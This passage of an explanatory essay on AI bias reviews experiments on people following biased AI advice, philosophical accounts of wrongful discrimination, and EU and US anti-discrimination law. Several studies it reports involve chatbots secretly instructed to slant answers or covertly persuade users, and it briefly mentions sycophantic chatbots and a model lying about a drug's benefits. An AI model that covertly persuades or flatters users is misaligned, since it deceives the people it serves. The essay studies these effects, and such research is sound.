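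The order was still disputed in June 2026, when Schaul reported Democrats' fears that it could tilt AI to the right. The tests show little sign of that. Brookings found no meaningful shift in mainstream chatbots apart from Grok, and most of the models in Schaul's later test still leaned left. Those results give some support to the conservative complaint behind the order, but not to the order's list of concepts.

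The order's two requirements can also conflict. An accurate summary of the research on hospital software would include the finding that Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. If the summary also discussed systemic racism as a possible cause, officials might disagree about whether it was truth-seeking or ideological.

Agencies also lack an agreed way to check compliance, since Brookings knows of no industry-wide benchmark for political bias. A company bidding to supply ChatGPT could cite OpenAI's finding that its models stay nearly objective on neutral questions, while a competitor could cite Schaul's test, in which 80 percent of answers gave only left-leaning arguments.

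## Experiments on people who use biased systems

A model's biased output affects a hiring decision or a vote only if it influences the person deciding. Lawmakers often count on people to stop a model's errors. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human supervision of AI in high-impact areas. Researchers can test this safeguard by randomly assigning people to receive biased advice, unbiased advice or none, and comparing their decisions.

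### A small bias that grows

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people to a model and back to people. Fifty participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65 percent of new sets.

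The network probably amplified the bias because the participants' answers were noisy. Participants were right only 63 percent of the time, so the network could reduce its errors by guessing the more common answer, as the image model did when it guessed "woman" for unclear pictures of cooks. When Glickman and Sharot added a 3-point bias to otherwise correct labels, the network also showed a 3-point bias, but when they added it to random labels, the network answered "more sad" every time.

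New participants then judged each set, saw another answer and could change their own. Some saw the network's answers and others saw other people's, and the researchers told two of the four groups the wrong source. The last column gives participants' first answers to each set, before they saw another answer to it.

| Actual source | Source participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" answers, first to last block |
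|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 51% to 61% |
| Network | Person | 17% | 51% to 55% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49% to 55% |
| People | Person | 11% | No significant rise |

Participants deferred more often to an answer they thought came from AI, whether or not it did. The bias in their own first answers grew most when the answers they were shown came from the network and were labeled as AI. Having people decide before they see a recommendation therefore does not fully protect against bias, because they can absorb it from earlier cases.

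People don't adopt a bias in full. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by 25 percentage points. Their own estimates rose by only about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

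Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement using pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 percent of the results showed White men. Participants chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager's. They picked the White man 32 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 percent afterwards. A group that saw abstract patterns instead of the pictures showed no significant change. The researchers did not test how long the effect lasts.

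### Choosing candidates with biased help

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 jobs. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified. A participant who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose either mostly White or mostly non-White candidates.

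The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked the résumés, and for the severe bias they recommended candidates from only one group. The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates and how often participants chose mostly White candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: favoured White | High-status jobs: chose mostly White | Low-status jobs: favoured White | Low-status jobs: chose mostly White |
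|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for non-White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias for non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants' choices were almost exactly as biased as the recommendations when the bias was moderate, and only slightly less biased when it was severe. Neither hiring experience nor knowledge of AI in hiring made a clear difference. Even participants who called the recommendations poor often followed them.

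Participants who called the recommendations unimportant were harder to sway only when severe recommendations matched common stereotypes about race and status. Their choices moved by an average of 4 points in that case, but by 49 points when severe recommendations went against the stereotypes. People may notice a familiar bias more easily than an unfamiliar one. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a separate test.

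Taking an Implicit Association Test before the task seemed to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13 percent, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices, so any benefit probably came from thinking about stereotypes rather than from the strength of a person's own associations.

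The design made the recommendations easy to follow, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good and participants could use the recommendation to break the tie without choosing a worse candidate. A manager who sees a clearly better candidate might overrule a biased system more often. The experiment is strong evidence that people follow biased recommendations in close cases, which are common when many applicants meet the requirements.

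### Chatbots with a political slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. All three were versions of GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions to produce the slants. Participants first discussed little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift towards support, compared with Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot had less than half the odds of Republicans who used the neutral one.

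The conservative chatbot did not make Republicans significantly more supportive of conservative topics, perhaps because they already agreed. On liberal topics, the liberal chatbot moved neither party detectably further than the neutral chatbot, which itself moved both parties towards the liberal position.

In the second task, participants divided a city's spare funds among four services, got the chatbot's comments and revised their budgets. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, for participants whose chatbot had the opposite slant to their party's.

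| Service | Democrats, conservative chatbot | Republicans, liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

About 54 percent of participants who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, but the chatbot influenced them about as much as it influenced those who did not. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people seemed slightly less susceptible, though mainly among Democrats discussing conservative topics. This is weak evidence that teaching people about AI would protect them, because people who know more about AI may differ in other ways that explain the result.

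These slants were probably much stronger than the small shifts that the Algorithms+Elections Project found when ChatGPT used its memory. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) is closer to ordinary use because it examined models' existing leanings. After five exchanges with models that favoured Joe Biden, participants leaned more towards him.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and made people discuss a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla instead gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot to use for any purpose. After four weeks, they modified the chatbots of some randomly chosen participants to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This continued for eight weeks. At the end, some of the participants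 with an unmodified chatbot had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that if the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1 percent of votes and the open conversation about 21 percent. The 1 percent estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

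One reason for the weak effect of hidden persuasion was lack of exposure. Although the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40 percent of the participants assigned to hidden persuasion never encountered the subject. But even among those whose chatbot argued its side, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open.

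A hidden slant had more effect when participants were already discussing the topic. In the same project, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and instructed it to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar ballot measure may therefore be influenced more than the main result suggests.

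The main experiment covered only one issue, and participants knew they were in a study, but it is still better evidence about everyday use than a study of a conversation lasting a few minutes. It also suggests that hidden persuasion could hurt a company's business, since participants rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

### Which warnings work

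Telling people that they are talking to a machine does little to make it less persuasive, probably because they already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When participants also saw the chatbot's persuasive purpose and instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. Since August 2026, the EU has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, but this result suggests that such notices won't protect users from persuasion.

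Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that developers can prompt language models to persuade and that the models' answers may be selective. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced opinion change by about 48 percent. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI overall.

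These results seem to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' finding that people who noticed a slant were no better protected against it. But Fisher and colleagues asked about bias only after the conversation, when participants might already have accepted the arguments, and they had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit. The randomised warnings are better evidence, although they left about half of the effect in place.

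Warnings may fail when a chatbot tells people what they want to hear. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants talked about a personal dispute to a chatbot that treated their behaviour as reasonable. Labels warning about this tendency changed how participants saw the chatbot but did not change its influence on them. People may have less reason to resist an answer that takes their side than one that challenges their politics.

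Warning people about errors can also make them less likely to follow biased recommendations. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute had students diagnose an invented disease from the colours of cells, with recommendations from an AI system that was always wrong about one type of sample. Students misclassified 29 percent of those samples when they were told nothing about the system's accuracy, 20 percent when they were told it was 80 percent correct, and 13 percent when they were told it was 20 percent wrong. The students who were told nothing later estimated the system's error rate fairly accurately, so they had followed it despite knowing that it made mistakes.

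After the researchers removed the system, the groups' error rates for the same type of sample were 19, 13 and 7 percent, but the differences were not statistically significant. In a later experiment, students who received a warning still made more errors with the biased system than students who worked without it, so a warning is a poor substitute for fixing the system.

Explanations have had mixed results. Vicente and Matute cite a review that found no significant overall effect on how well people and AI perform together. An explanation may need to show the bias itself. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested visual explanations of an AI system's bias in parole decisions and reports that they made people's decisions fairer.

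### When a reviewer corrects a bias or adds one

Recruiters can remove part of a system's bias by reviewing its recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored the gender fairness of recruiters' shortlists, with higher scores for fairer lists. The AI recommendations scored at most 0.699 on their own and 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them. Shortlists that recruiters made by hand scored 0.813, so review closed most of the gap between the AI's lists and the recruiters' own.

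Expertise alone doesn't guarantee such a correction. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that recommendations changed how much evidence people required before deciding, and that experts were as susceptible as novices. People may also check the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people monitoring a system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

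A person who often overrules a system can add a new bias. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. In a separate sentencing study, race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's advice, and Black defendants received longer sentences. The review suggests that the judges' own bias may be responsible. Users can also prefer a biased system to a corrected one. In *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (2021), participants preferred gender-biased career suggestions to debiased ones of similar accuracy.

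Reviewers are most likely to correct a system's bias when they have good evidence of their own and a specific reason to distrust the system. They tend to pass the bias on when the options look equally good or when they believe the system judges better than they do. They add a bias when they overrule the system more readily for one group than for another. An employer can tell which is happening by recording the system's recommendation next to each final decision and comparing the gaps between groups in both. Having reviewers decide a random share of cases without recommendations would also show how they choose on their own.

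## Arguments about when a systematic preference is wrong

An employer may find a gap between groups in its recruiters' decisions or in a hiring model's recommendations. The gap alone doesn't show that anyone did wrong, because many systematic preferences are desirable. A medical chatbot should favour true answers over false ones and safe doses over dangerous ones, and a hiring model should favour better-qualified applicants.

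Some desirable preferences conflict with what users reward. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models to be accurate and honest even though people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. They would also rule out well-meant lies, such as a model exaggerating a drug's benefits after learning that this makes patients take it more reliably.

Preferences that distinguish between groups of people are harder to judge. In 2021, US kidney specialists dropped race from the equation used to estimate kidney function but kept sex.

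### Sex and race in a kidney equation

Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. A high level usually means the kidneys are filtering poorly, but muscular people also produce more creatinine. Doctors use the estimate to set drug doses and to decide when a patient needs a specialist.

A 2009 equation for estimating kidney function used age, sex and race, and multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In 2021 Lesley Inker and colleagues published a replacement without race, which a task force of US kidney specialists recommended. The new equation still uses sex, so a 50-year-old man with 1.2 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood gets an estimate of 74, while a woman with the same age and creatinine level gets 55. Healthy young adults usually score above 90.

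The race term mattered most near cutoffs. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A white patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient of the same age and sex, with the same creatinine, had an estimate of 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 and did not.

Accuracy doesn't explain why the new equation kept one term and dropped the other. When Inker and colleagues compared the estimates with direct measurements, the old equation was typically 3.7 points too high for Black patients and 0.5 points too high for everyone else. The new one is typically 3.6 points too low for Black patients and 3.9 points too high for everyone else. So the typical error for Black patients reversed direction but stayed about the same size, while the typical error for other patients grew.

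The sex and race terms do differ in other ways. Men have more muscle on average, which explains the sex term. Researchers had also attributed the race term to muscle, but on weak evidence, and "Black" is a social category that covers people of very different ancestry. The direction of the error also matters, because an estimate of kidney function that is too high can delay a transplant, while one that is too low can bring earlier care but can also lead a doctor to prescribe too small a dose. Doctors can avoid much of the problem by measuring a second substance, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle.

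Which of these differences matters morally depends on what makes a systematic preference wrong. Philosophers have proposed several answers, and each works well for some cases and badly for others.

### Harm

Thomsen argues in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that an uneven effect on a group is morally bad when, and because, it causes harm. He imagines a hospital that uses a model to distinguish malignant tumours from benign ones. A missed cancer is fatal, and unnecessary treatment has severe side effects. The model is right for 99 percent of majority patients and 95 percent of minority patients.

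If nobody can improve the model's accuracy for minority patients, the hospital can equalise accuracy between the two groups only by misdiagnosing more majority patients. That would hurt some people and help no one, so Thomsen concludes that unequal accuracy is not bad in itself. But if better training could raise accuracy for the minority without making anyone worse off, the model harms the patients it needlessly misdiagnoses. The account is strongest in this second case, because it identifies who is hurt, how, and what the hospital should do about it.

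The account also helps explain the kidney decision. The typical error for Black patients stayed the same size, but delaying a transplant may do more harm than starting treatment early.

A harder case is a university that uses a model to fill exactly 100 places. Retraining the model can change which applicants it rejects but not how many. If it rejects more applicants from a minority, some of them are worse off, but an equal number of other applicants are better off, so the model doesn't seem to add any harm. Thomsen calls this the "musical chairs" objection. He replies that a rejection often does more damage to people who are already disadvantaged. Unequal treatment can also spread stigma and distrust to members of the group who never applied.

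Thomsen's reply works if the rejected applicants are more vulnerable. But suppose a university secretly prefers the sons of rich families to their equally able daughters. The total harm might be the same as under a fair procedure, but the daughters would still have a complaint. Thomsen allows for this, since he doesn't claim that only harm can make discrimination bad.

### Demeaning treatment

Hellman argues in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* that distinguishing among people is wrong when it demeans any of them. A state demeans nobody by refusing to license drivers under 16, but a company that avoids hiring women between 20 and 40 plausibly does demean them, because it treats them as likely mothers whose work counts for less. On this account, the company can't defend itself by showing that it bears women no ill will or that its prediction about maternity leave is correct.

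This explains what is wrong with rejecting the rich daughters. It also explains why it was wrong for a photo application to label Black people as gorillas, even though nobody lost a job or a loan. In the kidney equation, a race multiplier can suggest that Black bodies are a different kind of body, an idea with an ugly history in medicine. The sex term does not carry a comparable message for most patients.

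The view that a systematic preference is wrong because it insults people is harder to apply to the hospital software that predicted the cost of patients' care instead of how sick they were. A cost forecast is not an insult, and patients never saw it, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. If that was wrong, it was for some other reason.

### Compounded injustice

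In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues for a separate principle in such cases, which is that people have a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. A decision-maker compounds an injustice by treating it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that leaves the victim even worse off.

Hellman's clearest example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who wants life insurance. Abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that wants accurate prices will charge her more. The abuse would then harm her financially as well. Hellman thinks the insurer should charge Amy the ordinary rate and spread the cost among its customers. A single insurer that did so might lose business to its competitors, which is an argument for a law requiring all insurers to do the same.

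Hellman extends the principle to people whose disadvantages have a less direct cause. Aliyah lacks skills that employers want because the state underfunded her school. Darnell, who is applying for a mortgage, earns little because employers discriminated against him. His lender knows that judging by income hurts Black applicants, so it trains a model on credit history, health and marital status instead. But low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit and made him less likely to marry, and discrimination may have damaged his health. The new model could therefore compound the same injustice.

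Hellman's principle supplies only a reason, which other reasons can outweigh. She accepts that it may help only applicants who fall just short of the usual requirement. Under the principle, a lender with good evidence that past discrimination explains a gap in income should take that into account even if it isn't certain of the cause, and should give it more weight the stronger the evidence is.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, describes a hard case in which a state gives prisoners a personality test and releases those who are unlikely to be violent. One man fails because child abuse changed his personality. The test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse, so the state isn't exploiting the abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man what it owes any other prisoner who is equally badly off, equally responsible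 for his situation and equally dangerous.

This seems right. If another prisoner had the same personality because of an accidental head injury, it would be strange to release only the victim of abuse. Hellman leaves open whether people should avoid compounding misfortune as well as injustice. Eidelson thinks Amy's case feels wrong partly because she is already badly off and partly because the insurer seems to accept domestic violence as just another variable. Neither concern applies easily to an employer who rejects Aliyah for lacking a skill the job requires.

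### Disrespect

In his 2015 book *Discrimination and Disrespect*, Eidelson argued that the basic wrong in discrimination is a failure to give people the respect they are owed, both as equals in value and as individuals who make their own choices. The strongest example for this account is a recruiter who discards a woman's application because of her sex, without looking at what she has done. He wrongs her even if another firm hires her the next day at a higher salary.

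A learned model has no attitudes, so any disrespect must come from the people who build or use it, or from what their conduct expresses. In *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, Sahlgren (2020) applies a modified version of Eidelson's theory to algorithms. He argues that algorithmic discrimination is wrong because it causes harm, conveys a demeaning message and encourages disrespectful behaviour by reinforcing stigma.

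Secret profiling is a hard case for Sahlgren's account. If nobody ever learns that a model disadvantages a group, the model may send no message and reinforce no stigma, so the profiling could be morally neutral in some narrow circumstances. He calls this conclusion striking, and defends it by arguing that trust and accountability require openness anyway. But this defence makes secrecy the main offence, whereas an applicant who lost a job because of her ethnic group would reasonably complain about losing the job too.

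These accounts are easier to combine than to choose between, because no single one explains well why the rich daughters, the sicker patients and Amy all have complaints. A developer who checks for only measurable harm or only insults will miss some problems, such as an insult that does no measurable harm or a badly chosen label that insults no one.

### Can a true statistic wrong the person judged by it?

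Los Angeles once required women who worked for its water and power department to pay about 15 percent more into their pensions than men, because women live longer on average and so collect more. The statistic was accurate, but the US Supreme Court ruled against the department in 1978 because the law protected each woman as an individual, and many women die younger than the average man. The EU's highest court went further in 2011, ruling that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums.

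One explanation is that the statistic is false of some of the people it affects, but every prediction has this problem. If the department had also asked about smoking and family illnesses, it would have judged each worker by the record of a smaller group, and some workers would still have differed from their group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eidelson answers that decision-makers may use statistics about groups such as women as long as they also pay attention to how a person's own choices set her apart. By this standard, an insurer may use the average accident rate for young men, but it does wrong if it ignores one young man's ten years of careful driving.

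Better information about individuals doesn't remove the deeper objection. Eidelson imagines a decision-maker who knows everything and picks the applicants who would perform best. In a society where Black people and women have had fewer opportunities, the group selected would be disproportionately white and male. Eidelson still sees a serious moral problem here, even though every judgement would be correct.

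He thinks the problem is the pattern that such decisions produce. When race predicts who has money and skills, employers learn to use race as a sign of skill. People who expect rejection then have less reason to train, which makes the employers' belief look correct. Friends and neighbours also tend to share a race, so when one person loses a job, others have fewer contacts and less help. A society with just as much inequality, but no link between wealth and race, would not have these problems.

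Imperfect predictions can make a disparity larger than the real differences between groups would. Suppose that 20 of the 100 applicants who would do best come from poor schools. On paper, these 20 look less like past successes than the other 80 do, and more like applicants who would fail. A model that picks the 100 applicants it rates most likely to succeed might therefore choose only 10 of the 20. Similarly, Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that racial inequality in crime risk scores comes from the nature of prediction itself. Because every method uses the past to predict the future, she considers removing inputs that correlate with race a superficial remedy at best.

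*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* defends the opposite view with the example of a bank whose model lends less often to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, all of which reflect discrimination elsewhere. The paper argues that calling this a bias that must be remedied assumes that justice requires a certain kind of equality and that anyone who adds to an unjust outcome acts wrongly. It says reasonable people reject both assumptions, and that many small contributions to an injustice may each be innocent. It concludes that activists and regulators should not impose that judgment on the bank.

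This is a fair warning against treating every gap as proof of wrongdoing. As a rule for policy, however, it favours leaving things as they are, because it adopts the least demanding reasonable view whenever people disagree. Eidelson's argument also doesn't depend on blaming the bank. If accurate lending keeps a harmful pattern in place, a government has a reason to change the pattern even if no lender has wronged anyone. It could subsidise loans or improve schools without requiring banks to make loans they expect to fail.

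### When identical treatment is the mistake

In 2025 Angelina Wang and colleagues argued in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that language models can be unfair by treating groups the same, not only by treating them differently. For example, US law requires men, but not women, to register for a possible military draft, so a chatbot that gives both the same answer about whether they must register is wrong. They also argued that calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling girls terrorists, because only the first insult matches a common stereotype. Google's Gemini chatbot had this problem in February 2024, when it drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian. Google then paused Gemini's generation of images of people.

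Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of questions, 16,000 in total. Only some of the questions involve a difference between groups that should affect the answer. The researchers gave each model two scores. Difference awareness is how often the model correctly distinguishes the groups when the difference should affect the answer. Contextual awareness is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

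Suppose 50 of 100 questions involve a relevant difference between groups. A model distinguishes the groups on 30 questions and is right on 24 of them. Its difference awareness is 24 in 50, or 48 percent, and its contextual awareness is 24 in 30, or 80 percent. Both scores are necessary because a model could score high on difference awareness by treating groups differently on every question.

The researchers tested ten models, and some that had scored almost perfectly on older tests of bias, including GPT-4o, did much worse on the new ones. Common methods of reducing bias could backfire, because a model that learns to ignore group membership ignores it even when it is relevant. The models are now old, but the finding applies to any benchmark on which the correct answer is always to treat groups alike.

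The objection from equal treatment is that a rule against distinguishing between people is valuable because it leaves no room for judgement. People who discriminate have usually thought they had a good reason, and the rule protects against bad reasons that look good at the time. Airports, for example, scan everyone's bags although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something dangerous. The philosopher Frederick Schauer argues that fairness sometimes requires ignoring real differences in this way.

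The objection is strong for jobs, loans and policing, where a mistaken distinction can seriously harm someone, but weak against correctly answering a question about the military draft. Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact from questions of value. A model's score on the factual questions measures its knowledge, while its score on the value questions partly measures whether it agrees with the researchers about which remarks are worst, so a low score on the value questions is weaker evidence of a fault.

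### Why scale matters

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a lender whose training data include several people named Jamila who defaulted, so its model learns to reject applicants with that name. If the name has no connection with race or another protected trait, the rule is silly but doesn't demean a group or compound an injustice. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that such an arbitrary rule is not a moral problem on its own, since Jamila can try another bank. It becomes a moral problem when every bank uses the same model, or different models trained on the same data, because she then can't borrow anywhere.

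A shared model can increase harm without increasing the total number of mistakes. Suppose 10,000 reliable people each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly rejects 10 percent of them, for 5,000 wrongful rejections in all. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, about 4,100 people get at least one rejection, but each person's chance of being rejected by all five is only 1 in 100,000. If the lenders share a model, the same 1,000 people get all 5,000 rejections. A fifth rejection does far more damage than a first, since it leaves the person with no loan. This gives Thomsen another answer to the musical chairs objection, because redistributing the same number of rejections can increase the harm.

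But exclusion from a whole market isn't wrong in itself, because accurate criteria also cause it when every employer shares them. Every hospital refuses to employ surgeons without a medical licence, so unlicensed surgeons can't find work, and nobody thinks this is unjust. Some of the systemic exclusion that Bone and colleagues measured had a similar source, since post-trained models agreed more about who was qualified.

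The licence is an unusually good criterion, though. Most hiring and lending models make many mistakes, and when many firms use the same model, even the best available one, its mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people. The more opportunities depend on a model, the stronger the reasons its users need for relying on it. When several models are about equally accurate, employers lose little by using different ones, or by choosing at random among applicants with nearly equal scores.

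Markets can also exclude people without a shared model. Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, discusses people who choose where to live with a mild preference about their neighbours' race. Each choice may look permissible, yet together the choices can do great social harm. Similarly, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that an online advertisement for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although it was meant to reach both equally. They attributed this to other advertisers paying more for women's attention. Nobody involved had to prefer men for these jobs, so looking for someone to blame would miss the problem.

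### Direct and indirect discrimination in law

Most countries use the terms direct and indirect discrimination for what US law calls disparate treatment and disparate impact. Hellman thinks it makes sense for US law to be stricter about disparate treatment than about disparate impact, because openly sorting people by race or sex usually demeans them and often compounds an injustice, while a neutral rule is less likely to demean anyone.

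Many lawyers distinguish direct from indirect discrimination by intention, but Thomsen shows that this doesn't work well. He describes an employer who wants to avoid hiring women and so prefers applicants with certain hobbies. The employer's ideas about women's hobbies are out of date, so the policy doesn't disadvantage women. Conversely, a developer with no ill will might include sex as a feature just because it was in the data. Thomsen therefore separates the motive for choosing a policy from what the policy does.

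Proxies make the distinction even less clear. In 1979 the US Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts rule that favoured military veterans for government jobs. Almost all veterans were men, but the court didn't treat the rule as a preference for men, partly because it also disadvantaged men who weren't veterans. Someone could similarly defend a model that marks down graduates of women's colleges, since most of the women it scores didn't attend one.

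US agencies have used the four-fifths rule to detect disparate impact. The rule comes from 1978 guidelines, which the EEOC has moved to rescind. If one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of an adverse effect. Suppose a screening model that penalises gaps in employment selects 200 of 400 men and 35 of 100 women. The rates are 50 and 35 percent, and 35/50 is 0.7, so the model fails, though it would just pass if it selected 40 women.

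The four-fifths rule works badly for very small and very large samples. If a firm interviews five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but interviewing one more woman would raise it to 0.8. With a large sample, a model can pass the test without ignoring race. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for White names was far too consistent to be chance, yet its ratio was about 0.98.

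### Justifying an uneven effect

A US employer whose test fails the four-fifths rule can defend it by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. An applicant can still win by identifying an alternative with a smaller disparity between groups that the employer refuses to adopt. Under EU law, an employer can rarely justify direct discrimination, but it can justify a neutral rule that serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

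Eidelson notes that such requirements come in a weak form and a strong one. A hiring test that raises the share of successful hires from 60 to 61 percent and halves the number of women hired would meet the weak form, which requires only that the test really serve the employer's goals. It might fail the strong form, which requires a benefit large enough to justify the effect on women.

The philosophical accounts fit these rules unevenly. In 1977 the US Supreme Court accepted a woman's claim against a minimum height for prison guards. Injustice did not make women shorter than men, so Hellman's principle about compounding injustice can't explain the decision. Eidelson's argument can, because a needless height rule keeps women out of a traditionally male job whatever the cause of the height difference. Hellman's principle better fits a 1969 decision against a paper company's seniority system,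 which effectively kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. Hellman (2017) revives the reasoning of that decision in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*.

The law also limits the remedies. Thomsen expects that minimising harm will often require treating groups differently, for example with separate cutoffs. But since 1991 US law has forbidden employers to use different cutoffs on employment tests because of race or sex, so they have to look for a better test instead.

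### Current rules in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers and users without requiring anyone to prove discrimination first. Since February 2025 it has banned some uses, including predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of their personality, and inferring a person's race or political opinions from their face. It classes hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. They may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if they can't detect or correct a bias without it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

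US federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact rules low priority. More than a year later, the Office of Legal Counsel questioned whether the employment provisions were constitutional. Its opinions don't bind the courts, and private citizens can still sue. Some states have added their own rules. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, or to use zip codes as a proxy for them.

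The lawsuit against Workday is a private case of this kind. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and never got one. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 the judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his claims of disparate impact proceed. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly given it part of the work of rejecting applicants. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

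In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join his age claim. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools in the period at issue. A small preference against older applicants could therefore affect a very large number of people, many of them at several employers.

For the age claim, the applicants have to identify a practice that disadvantages older people, but they don't have to prove that Workday meant to exclude anyone. Workday can answer that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to establish than business necessity, the defence to race and sex claims. This defence might cover a model that marks people down for outdated skills, even if most of the people it rejects are over 40, but a model that responds to graduation dates would be much harder to defend.
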